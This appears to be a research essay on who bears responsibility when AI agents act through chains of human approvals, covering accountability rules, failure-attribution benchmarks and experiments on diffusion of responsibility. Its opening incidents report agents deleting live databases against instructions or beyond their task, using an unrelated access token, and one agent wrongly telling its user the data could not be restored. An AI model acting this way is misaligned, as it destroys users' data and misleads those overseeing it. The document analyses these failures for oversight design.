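In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had told it to make no more changes without his permission. The agent deleted his live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives, and then told him wrongly that he could not restore it. The only relevant human decision was a refusal, so no chain of approvals led to the deletion. Lemkin could read the agent's messages, but no technical control stopped it from acting against his instructions. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and said that this should never have been possible. The company then began automatically separating test databases from live ones and added a mode in which the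 agent can plan but not change anything.

In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, had been involved in a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services the previous December. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. Amazon said that the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one region of mainland China and that the cause was user error, not AI. The company said that Kiro requests authorization by default, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any other tool.

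Amazon's account is probably right about the permissions, but it doesn't show that the tool was irrelevant, since a person with the same access might not have chosen to delete the environment. Either way, an approval was missing. Amazon afterwards required a second person to review access to live systems. That remedy suits this accident because a single step caused all the harm, and a reviewer who read "delete the environment" would have seen the outcome. It would not have helped in the case of the six managers, who did review their steps.

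The third case, from April 2026, is a little closer to an approval chain. Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software for car-rental firms. A coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude model in the Cursor editor was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live data at Railway, a hosting provider. The deletion took about nine seconds and also removed the backups that Railway kept in the same place.

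Nobody approved the deletion, and the agent exceeded its task, but several earlier decisions had combined to make the deletion possible. Somebody at PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, and Crane said he had not known that it could also delete data. Railway had decided not to ask for confirmation when a request came with a valid token, and to store those backups alongside the data. Each decision was tolerable as long as the others were harmless, and no one person could see all of them. Crane criticized Cursor and Railway. Railway recovered the data and changed its system so that such deletions no longer take effect immediately.

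These three incidents show that companies can discover too late how much authority they have granted. None of them involved people knowingly approving an agent's plan one step at a time while nobody accepted the overall result. The MAX remains better evidence of that pattern, even though it involved no AI agent.

### What the cases support

If each approver answers for a share of the outcome, some of the responsibility in the MAX case falls on named people. Leverkuhn and Teal approved an important expansion, and Teal, on the committee's account, did so without fully understanding the system. It was reasonable to expect a chief project engineer to ask which sensor it used. But the shares are very uneven. The FAA official who agreed to the new manual relied on the information they had received, and one engineer asked the right question but was falsely told that MCAS would shut itself down.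 On Thompson's view of advice, some of the responsibility for that engineer's mistake passes to the colleague who gave the false answer.

The case against the organization is the strongest. Boeing's records contained the simulator result, the sensor question and the new limit, and its procedures let different people settle each one separately. It also had a commercial reason to avoid calling MCAS new. This is more than the collective knowledge that worried the court in the false-claims case, because Boeing could have put the pieces together and had employees who were asking it to. But the only crime it admitted was deceiving the FAA, so we can learn little from the prosecution about whether a court would punish a company for failing to look at the total.

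The MAX case gives only limited support to the view that nobody is responsible. Two reviews found that people had followed the established process, so there may well have been a gap in the rules. But an epistemic void requires that everyone had good reason to believe the wrong thing, and several Boeing engineers had doubts and wrote them down. The PocketOS case fits the view better, although even there somebody could have tested what the token was able to do.

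Teal's case shows that naming an owner is not enough. He told the committee that his job was to make sure the airplane met all its requirements, and he had the authority to stop a change, but he still approved one that he did not fully understand. An owner who had seen the limit rise from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, together with the number of sensors and the ten-second test, would have been in a far better position to refuse.

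Liability without proof of fault would have spared the families a dispute over which engineer or manager had been careless. The families of those killed in Ethiopia avoided that dispute anyway, because Boeing accepted liability for the deaths in civil court in 2021. Many of them still fought the Justice Department's deal with Boeing for years, even though compensation was on offer, because they wanted a trial.

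## Can the harm be traced to particular approvals?

The inquiries into the 737 MAX established who approved which change, but not how much of the disaster to attribute to each approval. That requires a rule for dividing responsibility, and the available rules give different results. In the case of the seven copies, five deletions were enough to ruin the database and the managers approved six. Depending on the rule, the fifth manager's share of the loss can be anything from none to all of it.

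### Four rules for six approvals

The but-for test gives every manager zero, because taking away any one approval leaves five, which are enough.

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* replaces this yes-or-no answer with a degree of responsibility, 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other decisions that would have to change before a given decision became pivotal. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each of the winner's voters is already pivotal, so *k* is 0 and the degree is 1. If the result is 11–0, five other voters would have to switch first, so the degree is 1/6. For the seven copies, changing one other approval to a refusal leaves exactly five approvals, each of them pivotal, so *k* is 1 and every manager's degree of responsibility is 1/2.

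The six managers' degrees of responsibility are one half each, so they add up to three. The total can exceed one because the degree measures how close an approval came to being pivotal, and several approvals can be equally close. But the degrees would need adjusting before anyone could use them to divide a loss. If each manager owed half of a $10 million loss, the customers would receive $30 million.

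The Shapley value divides a loss into shares that always add up to the total. We imagine the managers joining one at a time and assign the entire loss to whoever turns a harmless group into a harmful one. We then average the results over every possible order. Six managers can join in 720 orders. The fifth to join always makes the group harmful, and each manager is fifth in 120 of the orders. Each manager's share is therefore 120/720, or 1/6, of the loss, which is about $1.67 million.

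Almost all of those orders are imaginary, so we could instead look only at the order in which the managers actually decided. The fifth approval took the store below three copies, so the fifth manager is assigned the whole loss. People often reason this way about a last straw, and it does identify when a check would have helped. But under this rule, whoever controls the order of the requests also controls who takes the blame, and here that was the agent. The rule also has to specify which order it means. If the agent collects six approvals and then deletes the files alphabetically, the fifth deletion may be the one that the first manager approved.

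### Adding the agent

So far we have left out the agent, although it proposed every deletion. Suppose we add it as a seventh party and assume that no copy would have been deleted without its proposals. A group now causes the loss only if it contains the agent and at least five managers.

When seven parties line up in a random order, the agent completes the harmful group if at least five managers are ahead of it. That happens when it is sixth or seventh, so its share is 2/7, or about 29%. The six managers split the remaining 5/7 equally, so each gets 5/42, or about 12%. Calculating a manager's share directly gives the same result. She completes the group only if she is sixth (probability 1/7) and the one party behind her is another manager (probability 5/6), and 1/7 × 5/6 = 5/42.

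| Rule | Each manager | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Not a cause | A cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley value, managers only | 1/6 | Left out |
| Shapley value, with the agent | 5/42 | 2/7 |
| Actual order of the approvals | All of it for the fifth, nothing for the others | Nothing |

Adding the agent reduced each manager's Shapley share from 17% to 12%, although no manager did anything different. If the company's engineers split the agent into a planning program and a program that sends the requests, both are necessary for the harm, and each gets 13/56. The software's combined share rises from 29% to 46% and each manager's falls to 9%, even though the same requests go to the same people and the same files disappear. A company could therefore make its staff look less responsible by dividing its software into more necessary programs.

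The rules disagree less when every contribution was necessary for the harm. To simplify the MAX case, suppose that removing any one of MCAS's four dangerous features, such as its reliance on a single sensor, would have made it harmless. Each feature then passes the but-for test, has a degree of responsibility of 1 and gets a Shapley share of 1/4. Much of the difficulty in the example of the seven copies comes from there being one more approval than the harm required.

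### Why a share is not a measure of blame

All these numbers measure causal contribution, which is only one of the usual conditions for blame. They don't take into account what any manager knew, what she should have asked or whether she could reasonably have refused. They would be the same if all six had wanted to destroy the database. The manager who wrote to a colleague that somebody should count the copies gets the same 1/6 as the one who never read the request.

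Chockler and Halpern recognize this and define a separate degree of blame, which is a person's expected degree of responsibility, given how likely she thinks each possible situation is. Suppose a manager puts the chance that hers is the only request at 90%, the chance that all six managers approve at 8%, and the chance that exactly five do, including her, at 2%. Her degree of responsibility for a loss would be 0, 1/2 and 1 in those situations, so her degree of blame is 0.08 × 1/2 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.06. If she were certain that hers was the only request, her degree of blame would be 0.

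*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes a group of marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet. Each marksman's degree of blame is the probability he assigns to having the live bullet. A marksman who is wrongly certain that he has it therefore has a degree of blame of 1, given his own beliefs, even though his shot killed nobody.

Using the manager's actual beliefs is closer to what people ordinarily mean by blame, but it favours a manager who avoids finding out. If she asks fewer questions, she will think a disaster less likely, and the formula will assign her less blame. We could instead use the beliefs she ought to have had, but then we would have to decide how much she ought to have asked, which is the dispute the formula was supposed to settle.

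The degree of responsibility seems to match how people judge. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey, describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people counted triangles in groups. The measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility better than a simple but-for test or a rule based on how far off each player's count was. This is useful to a company that wants its staff to accept a division of responsibility as fair. But the participants weren't necessarily right, and counting triangles is very different from losing a customer database.

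Computer scientists have looked for a better rule for dividing blame among agents who act in turn. Triantafyllou and colleagues (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compared several methods and concluded that none is best, because the properties people want from a rule conflict. They studied average performance, so their approach can divide up a risk before anything has gone wrong. Under the Shapley value, each manager's share of the $100,000 expected loss from the six approvals is about $16,667, even if the fault never occurs. A follow-up, *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022), examines particular events in a particular sequence of decisions, as an investigator must after a loss.

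Triantafyllou and colleagues judge agents by outcomes, but they also note that one could instead ask whether each agent followed the rules. For the storage company, that would mean asking whose job it was to count the copies.

### Finding the faulty step in an agent's log

Applying any of these formulas requires knowing which acts contributed to the harm. When AI agents do the work, those acts may be among several hundred steps in a log. Researchers are trying to get language models to identify them, a task they call automated failure attribution.

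The first widely used test was Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Human experts labelled each run with the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In the original experiments, the best results were 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for the right step. *AgenTracer* then outperformed large general models with a small model trained on failures created by inserting faults and replaying runs.

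Accuracy has risen quickly since then. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) have a model map which steps used information from which earlier ones, then trace how a suspected mistake spread. Their system found the right agent in 72.3% of the Who&When runs and the exact step in 52.7%. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) reran ten earlier methods under the same conditions as their own, which did best, finding the right step 46.7% of the time. The two papers used different models, so we can't tell from these scores which method is better.

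Failures are much harder to trace in long logs. On LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, CoLFA found the exact step only 23.6% of the time and came within five steps 36.2%. Luo and colleagues gave the models the correct answer to each task on Who&When but not on LongRCA, which may explain some of the drop, and they tested only two fairly cheap models on the long runs. But a plan that takes months and needs hundreds of approvals looks more like LongRCA than Who&When, where most runs have about nine steps.

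The highest scores come from *Who&When Pro*, a newer benchmark of 12,326 failed runs. Its developers replayed the beginning of successful runs, inserted an error in each and let the agents continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the runs in which the error turned success into failure, so they knew in advance which error caused each failure. On 300 of the text runs, DeFA found the exact faulty step 80.3% of the time.

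Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, give a reason for caution about such scores. In two of the benchmark's agent systems, a simple classifier that read each step's reasoning in isolation picked the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs. The inserted errors evidently leave recognizable wording. On another benchmark, a similar classifier found 66% of inserted errors but only 20% of those the agents made themselves. GPT-4.1, without training on the labels, found 55% of the natural errors and 48% of the inserted ones. DeFA also relies on models without such training, so its 80.3% may well reflect real checking, but the score alone can't establish that.

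### When no single step is wrong

Approval chains pose a more basic problem than accuracy, because a benchmark built by inserting an error into a successful run presupposes that each failure has a decisive step. In the seven-copies case, no approval meets the Who&When definition, because none was pivotal. The agent's plan does, since the agent could have compared the deletions with one another and stopped at four. But if the log begins with the first request, it omits the plan. Systems such as DeFA and CoLFA always return a step, so they could easily return a manager's approval instead.

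*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) examines handoffs, where one agent uses what another has produced. In one case, a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart, and the next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy. Tracing the wrong answer to its source would lead to the program, which was right. BLADE therefore checks at each important handoff whether the receiver introduced an error, passed one on or repaired it. This raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on the four sets of runs where Guo and colleagues measured it. Yet all six handoffs from the storage agent to the managers could pass such an audit, because the label "redundant" was true of each copy and each manager used it for the purpose stated.

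*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step differently, as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If somebody later in the chain has the explicit job of catching a mistake and misses it, the paper attributes the failure to that person's step instead of the original mistake. Under this definition, the decisive step is the fifth approval if checking the total was part of each manager's job. If it was nobody's job, the decisive step is more likely to be the agent's plan. The answer therefore depends on job descriptions, which the log may not include.

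*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the decisive step and the origin, where things first began to go wrong, as answers to different questions. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lets a run have several failing steps, each with a reason and a better action, and attributes much of the models' earlier poor performance to benchmarks that accept only one cause. That explanation may be too generous to the models, but allowing several causes suits approval chains better, since an accurate answer for the seven copies would list a plan, a badly designed form and perhaps some of the approvals.

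People disagree about these labels too, especially in long runs. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators marked the critical error in each of 486 failed runs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.91 for customer-service-style tasks averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for programming tasks averaging 120 steps. If careful readers differ that much, a company should not discipline a manager because one program labeled her step the critical error.

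### What a usable log contains

Chen and colleagues measured how much a fuller log helps. They estimate that at least 21% of the cases in Who&When can't be attributed reliably because it records what each agent produced but not what it received. They collected 220 failed runs with complete records: the task, the instructions and messages each agent received, its output, its tool use, and the configuration and design of the system. An AI investigator that could search these records found the right step in 30% of runs. This fell to 19% without the inputs, and to 17% without the inputs or the system information.

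An entry such as "Manager 5, approved, 10:42" is equivalent to an output-only log, because it records the manager's decision but not her input, which is whatever was on her screen.

Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, distinguishes evidence that people followed a process from evidence that lets someone reconstruct the decision and judge whether it was adequate. A company can have plenty of the first and very little of the second. Solozobov groups the contents of a decision record under six headings:

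- the context, including the data available at the time
- the logic, such as the model version and the rules applied
- the boundary with other systems
- indications of how good the decision was
- any human override
- the time, with cryptographic protection against later changes

By his own scoring, systems that follow fixed rules can completely fill in five of the six, while systems of AI agents can completely fill in none. The scores come from one independent researcher's analysis on paper, so they are less valuable than the list. He also concedes that such records cannot show whether a reviewer really considered an override or only followed the procedure.

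The records a company should keep also depend on which rule it plans to apply afterwards. To identify who came fifth, it needs reliable times for both the approvals and the deletions. To calculate the degree of responsibility or the Shapley value, it needs the minimum number of copies required that day and a way to work out what would have happened under combinations of decisions that nobody made. The degree of blame depends on what each manager believed, and what she saw on her screen is only partial evidence of that. The log should also include refusals. Otherwise, an agent could send a rejected request to a second manager, and an investigator would find only the second manager's approval.

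### Rerunning the chain

Even a perfect log can't establish a cause by itself, because it doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence just by reading a finished transcript. They want investigators to restore the system to an earlier moment, change only the suspected part of the history and let the agent continue. The storage company could restore the system to just before the fifth request, substitute a refusal and see whether the agent stops, asks the sixth manager or sends the same request to someone else.

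An investigator who compares restored copies of a system only with one another can miss errors in the restoration. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each one several times. When every restored process started from the same random seed, the copies always agreed with one another. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the current position in the sequence of random numbers. After they restored that as well, all 24 matched the original run.

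Rerunning has so far brought modest gains, raising step-level accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. Better engineering can't fully solve the problem for approval chains, because the company can restore the agent to its earlier state but not the sixth manager. The company can ask her whether she would have approved after a colleague's refusal, but she would answer already knowing about the loss.

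### Secrecy, cost and plausible explanations

The records often belong to several firms. The storage company holds the approvals, the agent's supplier holds the plan, and a third company may run the underlying model. Solozobov expects evidence to be split this way whenever agents delegate across commercial interfaces, and a firm that fears a lawsuit has little reason to volunteer its part. Strict liability reduces the need for such evidence, since victims do not have to prove carelessness. A hosted model may also make an exact rerun impossible, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp found on the one service they tried. Logs may be lost too, since an agent told to cut storage costs might well propose deleting them. Keeping full logs creates a privacy problem, because they contain whatever the agent read, including customers' data.

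Reading logs has become cheaper. On LongRCA, with the same model, checking a run one step at a time used about 950,000 tokens (word fragments), while CoLFA used 22,400. Per correct answer, step-by-step checking used 12.4 million tokens and CoLFA used 103,000, so the older figure is about 120 times as high. But the company doesn't know which answers are correct, and the tool is right less than a quarter of the time, so somebody still has to check each result. That person's time probably costs more than the tokens.

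Models can also give convincing but wrong explanations of a failure. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested AI judges on deciding whether an agent or a badly designed task was at fault. The best judge could run code to test its theories, and its agreement with humans was 0.83, not far below the 0.93 among the humans themselves. Weaker models blamed the task too often and invented plausible defences of the agent. Such a judge might defend the storage agent by reporting, correctly, that it had labelled every copy accurately and obtained approval for each deletion.

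Judges also rely heavily on the agent's account of its reasoning. When Xu and Gao removed that account from the logs, three models' accuracy at finding the faulty step fell by 42 to 46 percentage points. Given IMDA's warning about such reasoning in the midnight booking, an agent that misdescribes its reasons could mislead the software that investigates it. The storage company should therefore have the storage system, not the agent, record the number of copies before and after each deletion.

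## Does dividing approval make people less careful?

When six managers each approve one deletion, a log can record their approvals but not how much thought each manager gave. Companies add approvers because they expect several people to catch more mistakes than one person would. If each approver checks less carefully because the others are there, some of that benefit is lost.

A second approver can improve the chance of catching a bad request even if sharing the job makes both approvers less careful. Suppose one manager working alone catches a bad request 80% of the time. Two managers who check the same request just as carefully, and make independent mistakes, catch it 96% of the time. If having a colleague lowers each one's rate to 70%, the pair still catches 91%. The pair does worse than one careful manager only if each falls below about 55%. The six storage managers each checked a different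 request, so there was no second check to make up for any loss of care.

An approver who shares a decision may feel less responsible for the result, put less effort into checking, or get less blame afterwards. People often call all three "diffusion of responsibility", though Naumov and Tao's formal definition means only that several agents could each have prevented the outcome. The three effects can occur separately. A manager may feel fully responsible and still overlook more. Blame comes from other people after the event, so it affects how carefully she checks only if she expects it.

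### Blame after delegation

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured blame by letting people pay to punish one another. They put students in Zurich into groups of four, each with a decider, a deputy and two recipients. The decider could split 20 points equally, or give himself and the deputy 9 each and the recipients 1 each. He could also let the deputy choose, who gained just as much as he did from the unfair division. One recipient, picked at random, could then give up 1 point to deduct up to 7 points from the others. Each point was worth 3 Swiss francs, about $2.40.

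The table shows the average number of points that recipients took after an unfair division. The first two rows come from one version of the experiment, with 144 students. The last row comes from a separate version, with 132 students, in which the decider could delegate only to a die.

| Who chose the unfair division | Taken from the decider | Taken from the deputy |
|---|---|---|
| The decider | 4.27 | 0.75 |
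| The deputy, after delegation | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The die, after delegation | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to a person reduced the decider's punishment by about two-thirds. Total punishment hardly changed (5.02 points without delegation and 5.27 with it), so the punishment shifted to the deputy. Deciders seem to have expected this. When recipients could punish, 56% of the 36 deciders delegated, compared with 17% of 35 when recipients could not. Delegating also had the highest expected payoff, at 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair division and 4.73 for the unfair one.

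In this game, delegation mainly changed who took the blame and had little effect on the recipients. When punishment was possible, 39% of groups ended up with the unfair division if the decider could delegate, and 38% if he could not.

In another version, the decider could either choose the fair division or delegate, so he could get the unfair division only by delegating. When the deputy chose the unfair division, recipients still took only 1.53 points from the decider. A finance manager who cannot delete files herself, but can set an agent and six approvers to work, is in a rather similar position.

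Deputies can be blamed even when they have no good option. Oexl and Grossman (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, gave some intermediaries a choice between two unfair outcomes. Recipients punished these intermediaries more than when the decider picked one of the outcomes directly. People whose approval forms offer only bad choices could be blamed in the same way. But using an intermediary does not always protect the decision maker. When a spokesperson announced an unfair decision in Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?*, recipients punished both the spokesperson and the decision maker more, because of how the spokesperson delivered the news.

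### Blame in a chain of votes

In an approval chain, several people choose, rather than one as in delegation. In *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting* (2014), Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy studied 144 students in groups of three voters and three recipients. The voters voted one after another on whether everyone would get 5 points or each voter would get 9 and each recipient 1. The majority decided, and recipients could punish as before.

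After an unfair result, recipients took the following from each kind of voter, on average:

- 2.12 points from the voter whose vote completed the unfair majority
- 1.72 from others who voted for it while the result was still open
- 0.86 from those who voted for it after the result was settled
- 0.15 from those who voted against it

Bartling and colleagues call the voter who completes the majority "pivotal", even if the next voter would otherwise have completed it. By this definition, the fifth storage manager is pivotal. She could expect a little more blame than the first four, and the sixth could expect less. But the extra blame came mostly from cases in which the last voter broke a tie. When the second voter completed the majority, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

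Some voters avoided completing the majority. Forty-three people consistently chose the unfair division when they voted last and the others were split. Nine of them voted for the fair division when they voted second and the first vote had been unfair, probably hoping that the last voter would decide the outcome. Nine is a small number, and in the version published in 2015 the researchers claim only that their data suggest such avoidance.

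Later experiments suggest that the extra blame for casting the deciding vote may not be robust. *Blame and praise* (Bhatia, Fischbacher and colleagues, 2025) used groups of five who voted in turn, with 30 voters and 30 recipients in each of three versions. When recipients could only punish, they took 1.52 points from the voter who completed the unfair majority, 1.18 from the one who started it and 0.99 from the one in between. When they could also reward voters, they no longer singled out the voter who completed the majority. The best predictor of punishment was which way a person had voted. Recipients also differed widely, as some hardly punished anyone, some targeted the voter who completed the majority, and others punished everybody who had chosen the unfair division.

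Kraus (2023), in *An experimental study on responsibility attribution in sequential decision-making*, could not reproduce the extra punishment. Recipients responded to how unkind a vote was. They also punished voters less for choosing an option that the experimenter had preselected, although this difference disappeared once she accounted for other motives. Caputo and Duch (2024), in *Pivotal Decision Maker, Agenda Power and Collective Responsibility Attribution*, found weaker evidence that people blame the completing vote when one member first chose what the group would vote on. That arrangement is closer to the storage company's, where the agent decides what each manager sees.

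So sharing a decision with others gives an approver in these games only limited protection from punishment. Recipients could see every vote, in order, and they punished most people who had knowingly voted to take their money. The storage managers might get more protection or less, since nobody in their chain could see how the approvals added up.

### When somebody else will do it anyway

Punishment after the event doesn't show whether people behave worse in groups. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) offered 252 participants in Bonn, mostly students, a choice between receiving €10 and saving a mouse's life. The researchers explained afterwards that the mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died. The mice that participants saved lived on in good conditions.

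Of the 124 who decided alone, 46.0% took the money. The other 128 decided in groups of eight without seeing one another's choices, and if even one member took the money, eight mice died. In the groups, 58.6% took it. The difference of about 13 percentage points is only just statistically significant. The difference in deaths was far larger, since fewer than half the mice died when people decided alone and all died when people decided in groups.

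This result can come from a simple calculation, without anyone feeling less responsible. Suppose €10 is worth 1 to a participant and the mice's deaths are worth −*c*. If she takes the money, she gets 1 − *c*. If she refuses, the mice survive only if all seven others refuse too. She gives that a probability of *p*, so her expected value from refusing is −(1 − *p*)*c*. Taking the money is better for her whenever *c* is below 1/*p*. Someone deciding alone has *p* = 1 and refuses if the deaths matter more to her than €10. A group member who puts *p* at 10% refuses only if they matter more than ten times as much to her as €10.

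The participants' beliefs fit this explanation. Those who thought their own choice was less likely to matter took the money more often, with a correlation of −0.54. But 17.9% of those who thought they had no chance of saving the mice still refused the money.

Falk and colleagues repeated the experiment with 481 people, who could keep €10 or have the researchers give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Of those who decided alone, 39.7% kept the money. In groups of eight, where one person keeping the money cancelled the whole group's donation, 58.3% kept it. When the members decided in turn and knew the earlier choices, 72.1% kept it, and only two of 30 groups' decisions led to a donation.

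Of the people who went first in the chain, 43.3% kept the money, about the same as people deciding alone. Once somebody had destroyed the donation, about 95% of those who came later kept the money, since refusing it could no longer help the charity. In a surprise second round, 76.7% of the first movers kept the money. Most of those who had given it up in the first round had seen others destroy the donation anyway.

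Unlike most approval chains, these groups needed only one selfish choice to cause the harm. When a plan needs everybody's approval, one refusal is often enough to stop it. The seven copies fall in between, because five approvals ruin the database and two refusals save it. But if the agent takes every rejected request to another manager until somebody approves, one willing manager is enough, and each of the others can tell herself that refusing is pointless.

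### When one refusal would stop it

Behnk, Hao and Reuben (2017), in *Partners in Crime*, tested how people behave when each of them has a veto, using 197 students in Spain. A receiver has to choose one of ten options, and her only information is a message from one or two senders. A fair message points to the option that pays everyone €10, while a harmful one points to an option that pays her €3 and a sender up to €17. With two senders, the harmful message goes out only if both agree.

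Behnk and colleagues measured how much extra money each sender would need to send the harmful message. Senders in pairs asked for €1.40 less than senders who acted alone, a large difference when the average was €3.28. The difference was similar whether the harmful message was a lie or an unwelcome truth. It cannot be explained by senders believing that the message would be sent anyway, because either partner could have stopped it.

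To check whether senders were only being kind to a partner who would also profit, the researchers tried a version in which the second person got the money but had no say in the message. Senders then asked for about as much as they did alone, so the effect depended on the partner taking part in the decision. Senders in pairs also reported less guilt. In the published version, *Shifting normative beliefs* (2022), Behnk and colleagues add that everyone involved, including the receivers, found the harmful message more acceptable when two people had sent it, although they did not expect pairs to send it more often.

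This is fairly good evidence that sharing a decision can make people feel less responsible, though only 39 lone senders and 71 paired ones gave usable answers. The senders also knew they were taking money from somebody, so the finding may not apply to a manager who feels no guilt because she believes she is deleting a spare copy.

Caspar and colleagues studied people further from the act in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (2022). Participants could earn small sums by having another person receive painful shocks. They sometimes gave the order, sometimes passed on someone else's, and sometimes pressed the button. Brain regions associated with empathy responded less when participants gave or passed on an order than when they delivered the shock themselves. A manager who clicks "approve" while an agent does the deleting is closer to giving or passing on an order than to pressing the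 button. But responding less to a victim's pain is very different from reading a storage request less closely.

Handing work to a machine can also make people less honest. Köbis and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, many of whom could earn more by misreporting the roll of a die. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% when they wrote explicit rules for a program to follow. When they only told the program how far to favour profit over accuracy, fewer than one in five asked for honest reports. Vaguer instructions made it easier to ask for cheating without spelling it out. This applies less to the six managers than to whoever told the agent to cut storage costs and let it decide how.

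### Looking and not seeing

None of these experiments measured how carefully people checked. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch measured this in *Lean Back or Lean In?* (2023), where 42 people searched images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone. The other half knew a robot had already inspected the boards, and they could see which defects it had marked. The researchers blurred the images except around the mouse pointer so they could record where each person looked.

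Both groups searched about the same area in about the same time. They gave similar ratings of their own effort and of how responsible they felt. But later in the task, after the robot had proved fairly reliable, people working with it found an average of 3.3 out of five defects it had missed, while people working alone found 4.2 of the same five. The researchers suspect that people working with the robot were looking without paying full attention.

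This small study is more worrying for approval chains than the games are, because nobody in it gained from letting a defect through. It also suggests that a company could miss the problem if it asked approvers whether they feel responsible, or timed how long they spend on a request. Its managers might open every request, read for a minute and sincerely report that they take the job seriously, while catching fewer errors than they would alone.

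The comparison involves expectations as well as sharing. People who have watched a robot get most boards right have good reason to expect few remaining defects, and people who expect few defects tend to find fewer. A storage manager who has approved 200 sound requests from the agent is in the same position, even if no colleague will review them.

### What a 93% approval rate means

Companies that sell AI agents have begun to publish figures on how people use approval. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 93% of the permission requests they see. This rate doesn't show how carefully users check, since they could approve that many requests whether they checked them closely or hardly at all. Anthropic does worry about approval fatigue, in which people click without thinking.

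Suppose an agent sends 1,000 requests, of which 70 are bad. A perfect reviewer refuses those 70 and approves the rest, so her approval rate is 93%. A bored reviewer who refuses 70 requests at random has the same rate, but stops only about five of the bad ones. To tell the two apart, we need to know which requests they refused. If the agent improves and only 20 requests in 1,000 are bad, the perfect reviewer's rate rises to 98%, and someone who sees only the rate might wrongly conclude that she has become careless.

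A single approval rate also combines requests to run a harmless test with requests to delete live data, and it is sensible to approve nearly all of the harmless tests. The six managers who telephoned the storage team had an approval rate of 100%, though each of them had been careful.

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users let the coding agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have stopped checking each step and started watching for trouble. That could be better or worse oversight, depending on whether they interrupt at the right moments, which the figures don't measure.

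These are one company's numbers about its own product, and they mostly cover a single user approving many steps. They provide some evidence about fatigue, but very little about whether people become less careful because others are approving too.

### What would settle the question for professionals

Nearly all the participants in the games were students, who met anonymously for an hour or so with a few euros or francs at stake. A professional approver has a job, a reputation, colleagues who will remember what she signed, and perhaps a licence to lose. All of these could make her more careful than a student who shares a decision with a partner. But 200 requests a day, a manager who wants quick answers, and months in which nothing goes wrong could make her less careful. We don't know which set of pressures is stronger, so we can't simply scale the laboratory effects up or down.

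The choice differs too. In most of the games, participants knew that one option would hurt somebody and that they would profit from choosing it. An approver usually gains nothing from approving a bad request except the time she saves by not reading it, and the hard part for her is noticing that it is bad. The games are therefore better evidence about people who suspect a problem and let it pass than about people who never see one.

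A company could learn much more by planting test requests among the real ones and using software to stop the agent from carrying them out. Airports test screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to the X-ray images of bags. The company would randomly assign each test request to one approver who knows she is the only one, two approvers who know about each other, or two approvers who don't know whether anyone else is checking. Comparing the last two groups would separate the effect of knowing about a colleague from the benefit of a second check.

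For each request, the researchers would record how much of it the approver opened, whether she caught the problem, and whether the pair did. They could survey approvers about how responsible they felt, and ask auditors who don't know the purpose of the study to assign blame for the problems that were missed. The study would then measure effort, sense of responsibility and blame for the same approvers.

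The researchers would need about 290 planted requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in an individual's catch rate from 80% to 70%, and more if each approver handles several of them. If only one request in 100 is a plant, so that approvers don't start hunting for them, each group would need about 29,000 requests in total. A large company with many agents could handle that many within months, but a small one could not.

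Some of the tests should use a whole sequence of requests, because six requests can each pass a careful check while their total effect is unacceptable. The company could plant a series of deletion requests that would together leave fewer copies than its minimum, and show the running total to only half of the approvers. If approvers who see one copy at a time let the series through even when they read carefully, and those who see the total stop it, the company should change the screen before asking approvers to pay more attention.

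## Do named owners prevent harm or only take the blame?

Somebody has to decide what approvers see, and in a company with outcome owners, the owner would naturally do it. Structural engineers and senior bankers have worked under similar arrangements for years, so companies can learn something from their experience, although most of it comes from failures.

### Why naming one person might help

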